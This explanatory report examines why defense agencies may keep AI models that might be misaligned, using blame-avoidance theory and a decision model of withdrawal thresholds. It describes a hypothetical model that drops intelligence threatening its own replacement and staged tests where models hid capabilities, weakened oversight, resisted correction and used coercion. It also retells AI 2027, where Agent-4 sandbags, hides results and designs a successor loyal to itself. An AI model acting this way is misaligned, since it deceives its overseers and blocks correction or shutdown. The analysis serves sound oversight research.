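# Mission need and unequal blame as barriers to withdrawing a security agency's AI model

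## How security agencies use AI models and who can withdraw them

Armed forces and intelligence services now do part of their daily work with AI models that private companies build. An official in charge of such a model may one day have to decide whether to withdraw it. The decision is hard when the model works well, staff rely on it every day, and someone has warned that it may be pursuing aims nobody gave it, but no available test can show whether the warning is right. The harm from keeping the model is uncertain, would be spread across many people, and may never be traced to anyone, whereas if the official withdraws it and a mission then fails, that official gets the blame. This difference is called "unequal blame", and people disagree about how far it keeps doubtful models in service and whether anyone should try to change it.

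A frontier model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Claude, is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a misaligned model might summarize intelligence but leave out anything that could lead the agency to replace it. A model is unverified if no available test can show that it is free of dangerous misalignment. With present methods, every frontier model is unverified, including the well-behaved ones, so the term does not imply that a model is misaligned. A tool is mission-critical if losing it would stop or seriously weaken an operation. Withdrawal means ending the use of a model already in operational service. It differs from declining to adopt a model because the agency has already trained its staff on the model and built procedures around it.

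Good behavior in tests does not prove a model safe, partly because tests cover far fewer cases than real use. If testers give a model 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and see nothing wrong, they can say with 95 percent confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. Over two million uses, a rate just under that limit would still produce nearly 6,000 bad results. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in service as it did in the test, but a misaligned model that can tell a test from real work may behave well in tests and differently in service. Testers have no reliable way yet to read a model's aims from the billions of numbers inside it. Clean results do make some kinds of misalignment less likely, but they cannot rule out misalignment that stays hidden during testing.

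In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In the memorandum, steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, and robustness extends to conditions outside those the designers intended. Both are hard to establish from outputs alone. The president gave officials 120 days to submit standardized test methods. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and that the United States "cannot easily walk away" from a technology it did not design. His assessment appears in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*,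 a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Maven and GenAI.mil

Two Pentagon systems show how uneven that dependence is. The Maven Smart System began in 2017 as a program for labeling drone imagery. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir developed the present platform and that the government owns it. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, maps and intelligence reports, and its algorithms identify possible targets such as vehicles and weapons stockpiles. Palantir maintains that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters story reprinted by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

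Maven is a platform on which commercial AI models run, not a frontier model itself. Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, was one of these models, and users have since worked with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok. An agency can therefore withdraw a model and keep Maven, as long as another model can take over the work.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Officials also said that about 6 million pages of text pass through the system each day, according to Terrill. All these figures come from people with an interest in promoting the program, and they measure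 only use. They don't show how many of the 13,000 targets analysts would have found by other means, so they can't establish how badly an operation would suffer without Maven.

The processes and systems that Maven has replaced are better evidence of dependence. The Marine Corps gave up its manual process for filing situation reports and now uses a Maven application. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Returning to the old way of working gets harder once the old systems are gone and new staff have never used them.

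Planners have come to rely on Maven too. During the Iran campaign, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, had data scientists build about 33 small applications inside Maven in two weeks. One summarized State Department cables that might affect access to bases and airspace. Another took about 15 seconds to summarize the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander, a job that used to take hours of staff time. About half of the tools are still in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports these claims from a single interview and found no independent confirmation of them.

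There is less evidence on the use of AI in cyber defense. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the officer whose team built an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps with little supervision) says it cut one cyber workflow at the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. The Army also wants an autonomous platform to help defenders neutralize attacks on its networks, but ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* describes a $2.6 million development pilot and no fielded system.

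GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal that gives more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chat models. Google's Gemini came first, in December 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and people use them mostly for documents, including planning, policy, logistics and administrative work and travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, more than 2 million people used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

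GenAI.mil may not be mission-critical, even though it has 2 million users. One official told a reporter that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, and complained that GenAI.mil could not be connected to an inbox. Losing one of its three models would slow a lot of paperwork but would probably not stop an operation, whereas losing a model inside Maven in the middle of a campaign might.

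### Who can stop a system

Individual users have the least power to withdraw a model. An analyst who distrusts a summary can read the original cables and is responsible for the product he or she passes on, but everyone else goes on using the model. Analysts can also face pressure from superiors to use AI. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that one official described an edict that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once.

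A commander can order a unit to stop using a tool or to use it only for some tasks. The commander is responsible for the operation and for whether the unit acts lawfully, and must still carry out the mission if the tool is withdrawn.

The authorizing official has the job closest to deciding whether to withdraw an AI model. In the US government, an information system needs formal permission to operate, called an authority to operate (ATO). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the process in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Staff first sort the system by how much harm a breach would do. They then choose and install protective measures, and an assessor checks whether the measures work. According to a vendor's guide, The Art of Service's *RMF Authorize Step*, the authorizing official then reads the assessment and a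 list of unrepaired weaknesses, and grants permission, grants it with conditions, or refuses. Monitoring continues afterwards, and the official can revoke the permission.

By signing, the authorizing official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation, in wording reprinted by the compliance site ATO Pathways. A named official is therefore formally responsible for a decision to keep a system, as well as for a decision to withdraw it. The argument about unequal blame would be weaker if signing had the same consequences as a failed mission. But in 2018 NIST was chiefly concerned with information security risks: unauthorized access, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. A model that serves its authorized users while pursuing aims of its own does not fit that list well, and an official could complete every step of the process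 without anyone asking about that risk.

The authorizing official's role itself has weaknesses. NIST warns in a footnote that authorizing officials may take a narrow or local view and not fully understand the risk they accept for the whole organization. A separate function, the risk executive, exists to supply the wider view. NIST also allows a mission's owner to serve as authorizing official, so the person who most needs the model may also judge whether it is too dangerous to keep. The authorizing official also decides how independent the assessor must be, within the limits of law and policy.

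Defense Department and intelligence officials helped write the NIST guide, but it does not bind national security systems unless the officials with authority over them approve it. The Pentagon does run an ATO process. It is testing AI agents on parts of the paperwork, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

Above the authorizing official, the chief information officer is responsible for information security across the agency and can bar a tool from its networks. Maven and GenAI.mil, however, belong to a separate Pentagon office led by Stanley. This was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until November 2026, when it became the Superintelligence Office, as UA.News reported in *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. In the AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made GenAI.mil one of seven projects with a single accountable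 leader each, and called for faster deployment and shorter approval times, MeriTalk reported. Leaders who are accountable for fast deployment have little to gain from pausing a tool.

The head of a department or agency is responsible for protection proportionate to the risk and can end the use of a model throughout the organization. NSPM-11 also requires the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to one year, including for mission-critical applications, and must personally report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days. Because the termination requirement depends on a company's pattern of conduct, one doubtful model from a cooperative company would not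 obviously trigger it.

The president can direct all the security agencies at once, as Trump did with NSPM-11, and answers to Congress and the voters. His memorandum holds commanders, directors and agency heads accountable in a paragraph about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. The memorandum does not name who would answer for keeping a model that turned out to have dangerous aims of its own.

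This list deliberately omits the developer. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, because no army wants a supplier to switch off its tools in wartime. As a result, the people who may know most about a model's faults can warn the government but must wait for an official to act.

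### Withdrawal, pause, restriction and phase-out

An official who takes a warning about a model seriously can respond in more than one way. Full withdrawal ends the model's use for every task. The agency immediately loses the model's benefits, and whoever ordered the withdrawal is held responsible for whatever goes wrong next.

A pause stops the model for a set time or until a condition is met, and leaves contracts, accounts and software in place so that work can resume. It makes sense if someone will use the time to learn more. This is hard with an unverified model, because the official may know no more after another month of testing.

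A restriction bars a model from some tasks but not others. An agency might prohibit its use for target identification but let staff keep using it to draft travel requests. The authorizing official can already do this by attaching conditions to the permission to operate. Restriction is probably the least disruptive response to a vague warning, but it protects the agency only if officials have correctly guessed where a misaligned model could do damage.

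In a phase-out, the agency sets an end date and moves the work to other models in stages. The Pentagon did this after its 2026 order to remove Claude, which followed a dispute over contract terms. One official estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September. A phase-out suits a dispute with a supplier, but it is much less suitable when the agency fears that a model is misaligned, because the suspect model keeps running for months and the last tasks to move may be those where errors would do the most harm. Exemptions, which are written permission to keep using a tool after an order to remove it, extend this period.

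How much an agency loses by taking any of these steps depends on the substitute, the other model or procedure that can do some or all of the work. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, called the Pentagon's former reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. The department now keeps several models, which makes it far easier to drop one. He added that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. Those comparisons are about performance, and the replacements, like Claude, have not been verified to be free of hidden aims.

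## The case that blame keeps a doubtful model in service

An official loses little by withdrawing a doubtful model when a good substitute is ready. The argument about unequal blame concerns the harder case, in which the substitute is worse and people may die because of the difference. According to this argument, the official will then want more evidence of misalignment than the public interest requires, and will keep some models that should be withdrawn.

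The argument starts from unequal blame. A failure after withdrawal has a date, victims and a signed order, but harm from a model that was kept may leave no such clear evidence. The argument also assumes that officials get no credit when a withdrawal prevents a disaster, because nobody sees the disaster, and that they care enough about blame for these differences to affect their decisions.

This report combines the argument from three bodies of work. The theory of blame comes from political science, and research on disaster policy offers evidence on whether the public rewards prevention. Writers on AI have described people who keep a suspect system in use, though mostly for reasons other than blame.

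### Visible failures and untraceable harm

Suppose a model helps an intelligence agency sort intercepted messages, and the director withdraws it in March after a warning from researchers. In May a bomb kills thirty people, and a message about the plot is found to have sat unread for nine days. An investigator can put the withdrawal order, the backlog and the attack on a single page. Neither the investigator nor the director can easily show whether the model would have found the message.

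*Blame Games in the Political Sphere* lists controversial events that set off political fights over blame, including a government's inability to confront threats such as terrorist attacks and decisions that deliberately impose losses, such as closing a military base. If an agency misses an attack after a model is withdrawn, the failure combines the two, because someone deliberately gave up a tool for finding the attack.

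Suppose the director keeps the model and it is misaligned. It leaves a small share of relevant messages out of its results, including those that might prompt someone to check its work. Over three years, several investigations fail, and analysts attribute this to poor sources or encryption. By the time anyone suspects the model, the director may have another job. The developer, the testers, the purchasing staff and the former director can blame one another.

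If a misaligned model caused a sudden and obvious catastrophe, investigators would look for whoever had ignored the warnings, and the director would be in a much worse position. The argument is therefore strongest for slow damage that looks like ordinary failure.

Gaps in the evidence also give an official a defense for keeping a model. In staged tests, models have concealed their capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to reach goals under pressure, according to Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. But Musheno added that studies had not shown that deployed frontier models have lasting objectives incompatible with human safety or control. An official can honestly cite that gap when deciding to keep a model, and again if harm comes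 to light later, but has no equally good excuse for having withdrawn a tool that worked.

### Disasters that never happen

Evidence from elections supports the claim that nobody rewards a disaster averted. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. They concluded that this distorts officials' incentives and leads the government to spend too little on preparedness. Withdrawing a doubtful model resembles preparedness in that the drawbacks are immediate and the benefit is harm that doesn't happen.

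Later research indicates that it is too strong to say the public doesn't value prevention. Surveys in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2025) found strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it, even in the groups most opposed. Respondents kept their view after hearing counterarguments, and they accepted higher taxes, less disaster relief and cuts to other programs in exchange for prevention. The paper also compared the survey answers with election results, which suggested that people vote on these preferences.

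Voters who want prevention may still not get it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates. Doubt about motives could also be a problem for a security official who withdraws an AI model on classified grounds, because outsiders would have to trust that the reason was caution and not, for example, a quarrel with the supplier.

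Preventing harm from a misaligned model is also probably harder to reward than preventing damage from floods and storms. Everyone knows that floods happen, and people can watch a levee hold back high water. An agency that withdraws a model cannot point to a visible threat like that. It could keep a copy and go on testing it, but with present methods it might never learn whether the model was misaligned. It is uncertain how far the disaster research applies here, because it concerns voters, and the people who judge a security official are mostly superiors, inspectors and legislators.

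### How officials respond to blame

The theory of blame avoidance goes back to the political scientist R. Kent Weaver. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians want above all to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and only secondarily to claim credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to be more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing decisions to someone else, or joining the popular side once it is clear which side that is. They even give up discretion that would let them claim credit.

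Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, later argued that people pay more attention to negative messages than to positive ones, and that politics full of negative messages tends to end in stalemate. In a stalemate, a model already in service stays there. The theory predicts reluctance to make a change that could go visibly wrong, not a general fondness for AI. The same fear of blame might have kept the model out if it had arisen before the agency adopted it.

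Weaver's 1986 article is about politicians who face voters, whereas authorizing officials and program heads are appointees. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) extends the theory to officeholders in general, for whom blame can end a career, ruin a reputation or block other goals. It quotes Weaver, "Those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed." Hinterleitner and Sager also stress that people react to the threat they perceive, which may differ from the real one. An official who feels secure, perhaps because retirement is near, might withdraw a model that an ambitious deputy would keep.

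Officials can try to limit blame before it arises as well as after. Hinterleitner and Sager describe two sets of methods for acting early, both taken from the political scientist Christopher Hood. One set, "policy strategies," reduces the chance that trouble will reach the political agenda. One such strategy is to choose policies whose benefits come early and whose drawbacks come late or fall on many people. Keeping a useful but doubtful model fits that pattern closely, while withdrawing it does the reverse.

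Officials use "agency strategies" to shift responsibility by delegating, sharing or postponing a decision. For example, those who grant early parole to potentially dangerous criminals often rely on expert commissions to back them up. An official who receives a warning about a model could similarly refer the warning to a review panel or order more tests. This may be good practice, since more information could improve the decision. But the model keeps running in the meantime, and the official gains a document to show if something goes wrong.

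Blame can also help to pin down responsibility, according to Hood's *The Blame Game*, a book about how blame avoidance shapes government. Boerbaitz's review notes that Hood treats blame as a lasting influence on institutions, not just a temporary problem for the people in them. If that is right, officials will probably continue to fear blame, but that fear doesn't have to favor keeping a model. It would also motivate an official to act on a warning if they expected to answer personally for ignoring it.

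The theory is less well tested than its popularity suggests. *On credit and blame*, a research note in *Policy Sciences*, pointed out that analysts often invoke credit-seeking and blame avoidance although neither is well understood. Testing is difficult because an official who keeps a model out of fear of blame looks much like one who sincerely believes the mission needs it. Experiments on blame can separate fear from sincere belief better than theory can.

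### The withdrawal threshold

A simple decision model shows how much difference unequal blame could make. It adds blame to the usual rule of choosing the option with the smaller expected loss.

Let p be the probability that the AI model is dangerously misaligned, and let L be the expected mission loss from withdrawing it. If withdrawal brings a 5 percent chance of a failure that would cost 20 units, for example, L is 1. Let D be the harm the AI model does if it is misaligned and stays in service. Withdrawal then costs the public L, and keeping the AI model costs p × D on average. The public is better off with withdrawal when

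p > L/D

The fraction L/D is the public's withdrawal threshold. The official's threshold depends on blame. Let a be the share of the mission loss for which the official gets the blame after withdrawing, and k the share of the harm for which the official gets the blame after keeping. Withdrawal costs the official a × L in expected blame and keeping costs p × k × D, so an official who cares only about blame withdraws when

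p > (a/k) × (L/D)

The fraction a/k is the blame ratio. If it is 1, the official and the public have the same threshold.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities for an AI model. Let L = 1, D = 100, a = 0.8 and k = 0.02. k could be this low if there were a 40 percent chance that anyone noticed the harm, a 25 percent chance that investigators then traced it to the model, and a one-fifth share of the blame for the official (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02). The blame ratio is 0.8/0.02, or 40, so the public's threshold is 1 percent and the official's is 40 percent.

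Between those two figures, the official keeps a model that the public would be better off without. At a 10 percent probability of misalignment, the public loses 10 units on average if the official keeps the model and 1 unit if the official withdraws it. But the official expects 0.2 units of blame for keeping it and 0.8 for withdrawing it.

The public and the official also need different amounts of evidence to reach their thresholds. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the model is misaligned than if it is not. Multiplying the odds of misalignment by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the starting estimate is 0.5 percent (odds of 1 to 199), reaching the public's threshold of 1 percent (1 to 99) takes a likelihood ratio of about 2, while reaching the official's threshold of 40 percent (2 to 3) takes about 133.

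An alarm that went off for 80 percent of misaligned models and 40 percent of sound ones would have a ratio of 2. To have a ratio of 133, it could go off for only 0.6 percent of the sound ones. Several weak warnings can be as strong as one such alarm, because the ratios of independent warnings multiply. One warning with a ratio of 2 would roughly satisfy the public, while the official would need seven or eight of them. Warnings that come from the same tests or the same research team are seldom fully independent, so the official could need more.

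Suppose next that the chance of tracing the harm to the model falls from 25 percent to 10 percent. Then k falls to 0.008, the blame ratio rises to 100, and the official's threshold reaches 100 percent. No evidence is now enough, since even an official certain of misalignment would expect as much blame for withdrawing the model as for keeping it. This matters for AI in particular because a misaligned model that concealed its effects would lower k, so officials could have the least blame to fear from keeping the models that are hardest to detect.

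The calculation leaves out a good deal, including the money spent on a sound AI model and the ordinary mistakes it makes. Withdrawal would avoid both, so counting them makes L smaller and lowers both thresholds. The calculation also assumes that a misaligned AI model is certain to do harm D. If only half of misaligned models did any harm, both thresholds would double, to 2 and 80 percent, and the official's would still be 40 times the public's.

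Another assumption is that blame grows in proportion to the loss, but an official can be dismissed only once. Suppose a and k are chances of dismissal, and withdrawal leads to a failed mission 5 percent of the time. The official then has a 4 percent chance of dismissal after withdrawing the model and at most a 2 percent chance after keeping it, however bad the harm. With those numbers, an official who cared only about the job would never withdraw it.

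The assumption most favorable to the argument is that officials care only about blame. Suppose an official also gives each unit of public loss a tenth of the weight of a unit of blame. The threshold becomes (0.8 + 0.1)/(0.02 + 0.1) × 1 percent, which is 7.5 percent, and the likelihood ratio needed falls from 133 to about 16. This modest concern for the public therefore closes most of the gap. The official still waits for much stronger evidence than the public interest requires, but ordinary investigation might plausibly supply it.

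### How mission need multiplies the effect of blame

A mission-critical model has a high L, which justifies some of the reluctance to withdraw it. The public's own threshold should be higher for a model that saves soldiers' lives every week than for one that drafts travel forms. But the official's threshold is L/D multiplied by the blame ratio, so each increase in mission need raises it by many times as much as it raises the public's.

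The table shows thresholds for several values of L and of the blame ratio, with D still at 100. The numbers in brackets are the likelihood ratios needed to reach each threshold from a starting estimate of 0.5 percent.

| Mission loss (L) | Blame ratio 1 | Blame ratio 10 | Blame ratio 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% (no new evidence needed) | 1% (2) | 4% (8) |
| 1 | 1% (2) | 10% (22) | 40% (133) |
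| 2 | 2% (4) | 20% (50) | 80% (796) |

Raising L from 1 to 2 adds one percentage point to the threshold when blame is equal and forty points when the blame ratio is 40. In the second case, the evidence needed grows faster than the threshold, from a likelihood ratio of 133 to nearly 800, because each further step toward certainty takes more evidence than the last. If L reached 2.5, no evidence would persuade the official to withdraw the model.

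Substitutes lower the threshold for withdrawal. If another tool can cover nine-tenths of the loss, L falls to 0.1, the official's threshold drops from 40 to 4 percent, and the likelihood ratio needed drops from 133 to about 8. The official is as biased as before, because the blame ratio is still 40, but a fairly ordinary investigation could now produce enough evidence. The public's threshold falls to 0.1 percent, which is below the starting estimate.

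That last result holds only if the substitute carries no risk of misalignment, as when human analysts take over the work. If the substitute is another frontier model with the same 0.5 percent chance of being misaligned, switching initially has no benefit for the public. To justify the switch, the agency would need a very small amount of evidence against the first model, enough to raise its chance of being misaligned to 0.6 percent.

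Mission need may also increase the blame ratio itself. When thousands of people depend on a model, more of them notice its withdrawal and remember who ordered it. In a department whose 2026 AI strategy calls for faster deployment, a withdrawal also goes against what its leaders have asked for. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in national politics, security arguments tend to override even major domestic concerns, as they overrode civil liberties during the war on terror. It mentions an exception in COVID, which some places, including parts of the United States, failed to treat as a security matter because of economic concerns. If the pattern holds for AI, describing a model as essential to national security would make withdrawing it look worse, whatever the size of L.

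### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025 about the development of very powerful AI, a committee faces this decision. The leading American company, OpenBrain, depends on a system called Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity. An older system, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which is strange unless Agent-4 has been underperforming on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often processes ideas about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

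OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to the less capable Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but all the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. *AI 2027* explains in a note that the probes are also prone to false alarms, so as far as OpenBrain knows, every warning could be false. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. Worried researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring while development continues at almost full speed.

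The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and in 2030 AI systems wipe out humanity.

In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the shared memory that lets its copies coordinate, brings in outside researchers and questions isolated copies about their past work. The copies contradict one another, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding results it could use to align the next system to itself. OpenBrain then shuts it down and restarts older models. According to a footnote, this was enough evidence for the company's leadership and would have been "far more than enough evidence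 for most people." AI 2027 thus has its fictional leaders require more evidence than most people would, as the argument about unequal blame would predict.

The first ending is what the authors found most plausible. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend the rest of the second ending as a plan. All of this is informed guesswork, and the vote counts are invented, so the scene can't show how a real committee would behave.

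It also supports the argument about mission need better than the argument about blame. The case for keeping Agent-4 rests on the harm of losing the lead to China, which is a very large L, and none of the arguments before the committee is about who would be blamed. A vote by ten people might also reduce each member's blame for either choice without changing the ratio between the two. The leak comes before the vote in both endings, so publicity doesn't settle whether unequal blame matters. But blame is extremely unequal in the first ending, where nobody survives to hold the committee responsible, so k is zero for the worst possible outcome.

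Later events in that ending show how waiting can make withdrawal harder. Senior officials come to rely on the successor, Agent-5, until losing it would feel as disabling as working without a laptop. Agent-5 also prevents the kind of evidence that would alarm the committee from appearing. A committee that postponed its decision to learn more would therefore face a greater mission need and have less chance of finding proof.

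The closer its competitors are, the more a leading AI company would lose by pausing. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has two strong rivals only one month behind. A closer race may instead reduce L for a government agency that buys from the leading company, because the rivals' models are possible substitutes.

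## The case that withdrawal should need strong evidence

Many defense officials believe that an agency should give up a working AI model only on strong evidence, mainly because of the harm withdrawal could do rather than the risk to anyone's career. If an intelligence unit loses a tool that finds threats in intercepted messages, it will probably find fewer threats, and people it could have warned may die. That loss begins on the day the agency withdraws the model, even if the model isn't misaligned.

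Withdrawal could also leave a country's own networks less protected. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior NSA officials argued it would be far harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems without Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Civilians in a war zone might also be worse off. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties it examined from US operations in Afghanistan to mistaken identification, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Anyone who accepts Work's forecast has to count those lives when deciding whether to withdraw a targeting tool.

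### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) made a version of this view official policy in its AI strategy of January 9. In it, Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, and the sentence comes from a paragraph about deployment speed, so he may have meant agreement among offices and plans rather than a model's aims. Either way, he wanted officials to tolerate imperfection for the sake of speed.

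The memorandum requires the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, certification and authorizations to operate, and must weigh risks "as if we were at war." A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that does not come from statute.

Three days later, at SpaceX's site in Starbase, Texas, Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as test and evaluation were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A reasonable argument for this view is that if a test delays a useful tool for a year, soldiers go without it and some may be killed as a result. Even critics of the strategy accept part of this argument. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an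 Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the Pentagon's removal of non-statutory barriers to AI as long overdue, but insufficient without the capacity to evaluate what the department deploys.

The strategy makes it harder for an official to stop a system. Suppose an authorizing official receives a credible warning and plans to revoke a model's permission to operate. The memorandum has no procedure for a model suspected of misalignment. The program's leader could take the revocation to the Barrier Removal Board as a blocker, and the board could waive the requirement behind it or refer the dispute to the deputy secretary. The official would then have to justify the delay to leaders who have already called such delays dangerous.

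An official who keeps the model is in a better position, because they can quote Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment if harm comes to light. The strategy therefore probably raises the blame for withdrawing a model and lowers the blame for keeping one, even if the mission and the model stay the same. *Hegseth at Starbase*, by the naval blogger CDR Salamander, quotes Hegseth's warning that persistent barriers to data access could lead the deputy secretary to "reassign or terminate personnel." That threat was about data, but officials with doubts about a model might think it applied to them too. CDR Salamander welcomed much of the speech but recalled that an earlier generation of Pentagon reformers had dismissed technology risk, with poor results for the Navy.

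Defenders could reply that Hegseth has openly accepted the risk on the department's behalf, as a political leader should, and that officials who follow his policy are carrying out a decision he was entitled to make.

### How much evidence the stakes justify

Under the threshold formula, withdrawal is better for the public when the probability of dangerous misalignment exceeds L/D, the mission loss divided by the harm. If L is 10 rather than 1 and D is still 100, the public's own threshold is 10 percent, even without any distortion from blame. Raising an estimate of 0.5 percent to that threshold takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 22. A warning with a ratio of 5 would raise the estimate only to about 2.5 percent, so an official who kept the model would be making the right decision.

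Blame can then raise the threshold further. With a blame ratio of 2, the official waits for a probability of 20 percent, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 50. The size of the mission loss justifies the first 10 percentage points of that threshold, while the other 10 protect only the official. With a blame ratio of 10, the threshold reaches 100 percent, so no evidence would be enough for the official to withdraw the model.

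These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because officials will cite the mission in either case. One check is to ask what the official would advise another agency to do with the same model, mission and warning. Someone who would tell a colleague to withdraw the model, but keeps it in his or her own agency, is probably worried about blame. Another check is how the official responds when the model gets access to weapons or network controls. This access raises D, so an official who is thinking of the public should accept weaker evidence for withdrawal. An official who fears dismissal might not, because losing the job is the same personal loss however high D is.

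Officials can consistently demand strong evidence before they withdraw a model and still restrict it on a fairly weak warning. Suppose that barring the model from its riskiest tasks loses 2 units of value and prevents half of the harm, or 50 units. This restriction is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2/50, or 4 percent. Full withdrawal would lose another 8 units and prevent the other half of the harm, so the further step would be worthwhile only above 16 percent.

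### False alarms

Each withdrawal based on a false alarm takes a sound model out of service. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 models are misaligned and that a test flags 80 percent of misaligned models and 40 percent of sound ones. The test would flag 4 misaligned models and 398 sound ones. If L is 10 and all 402 are withdrawn, the public would lose 4,020 units and avoid 400 units of harm, so its loss would be about ten times its gain.

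This is a good argument against acting on a poor test, but also for building a better one. If the test flagged only 2 percent of sound models, it would produce about 20 false alarms. Withdrawing the 24 flagged models would then cause 240 units of harm and still prevent 400. People who want strong evidence before a withdrawal should therefore want extensive testing, but the January strategy pressures officials to do less.

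The Pentagon also has few people to do this work, and if nobody collects evidence, a rule that requires strong evidence will keep every model in service. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a review of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six of them had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to represent the whole department. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the GAO also found staffing and planning gaps across the department's responsible AI work. The division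 in charge had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April.

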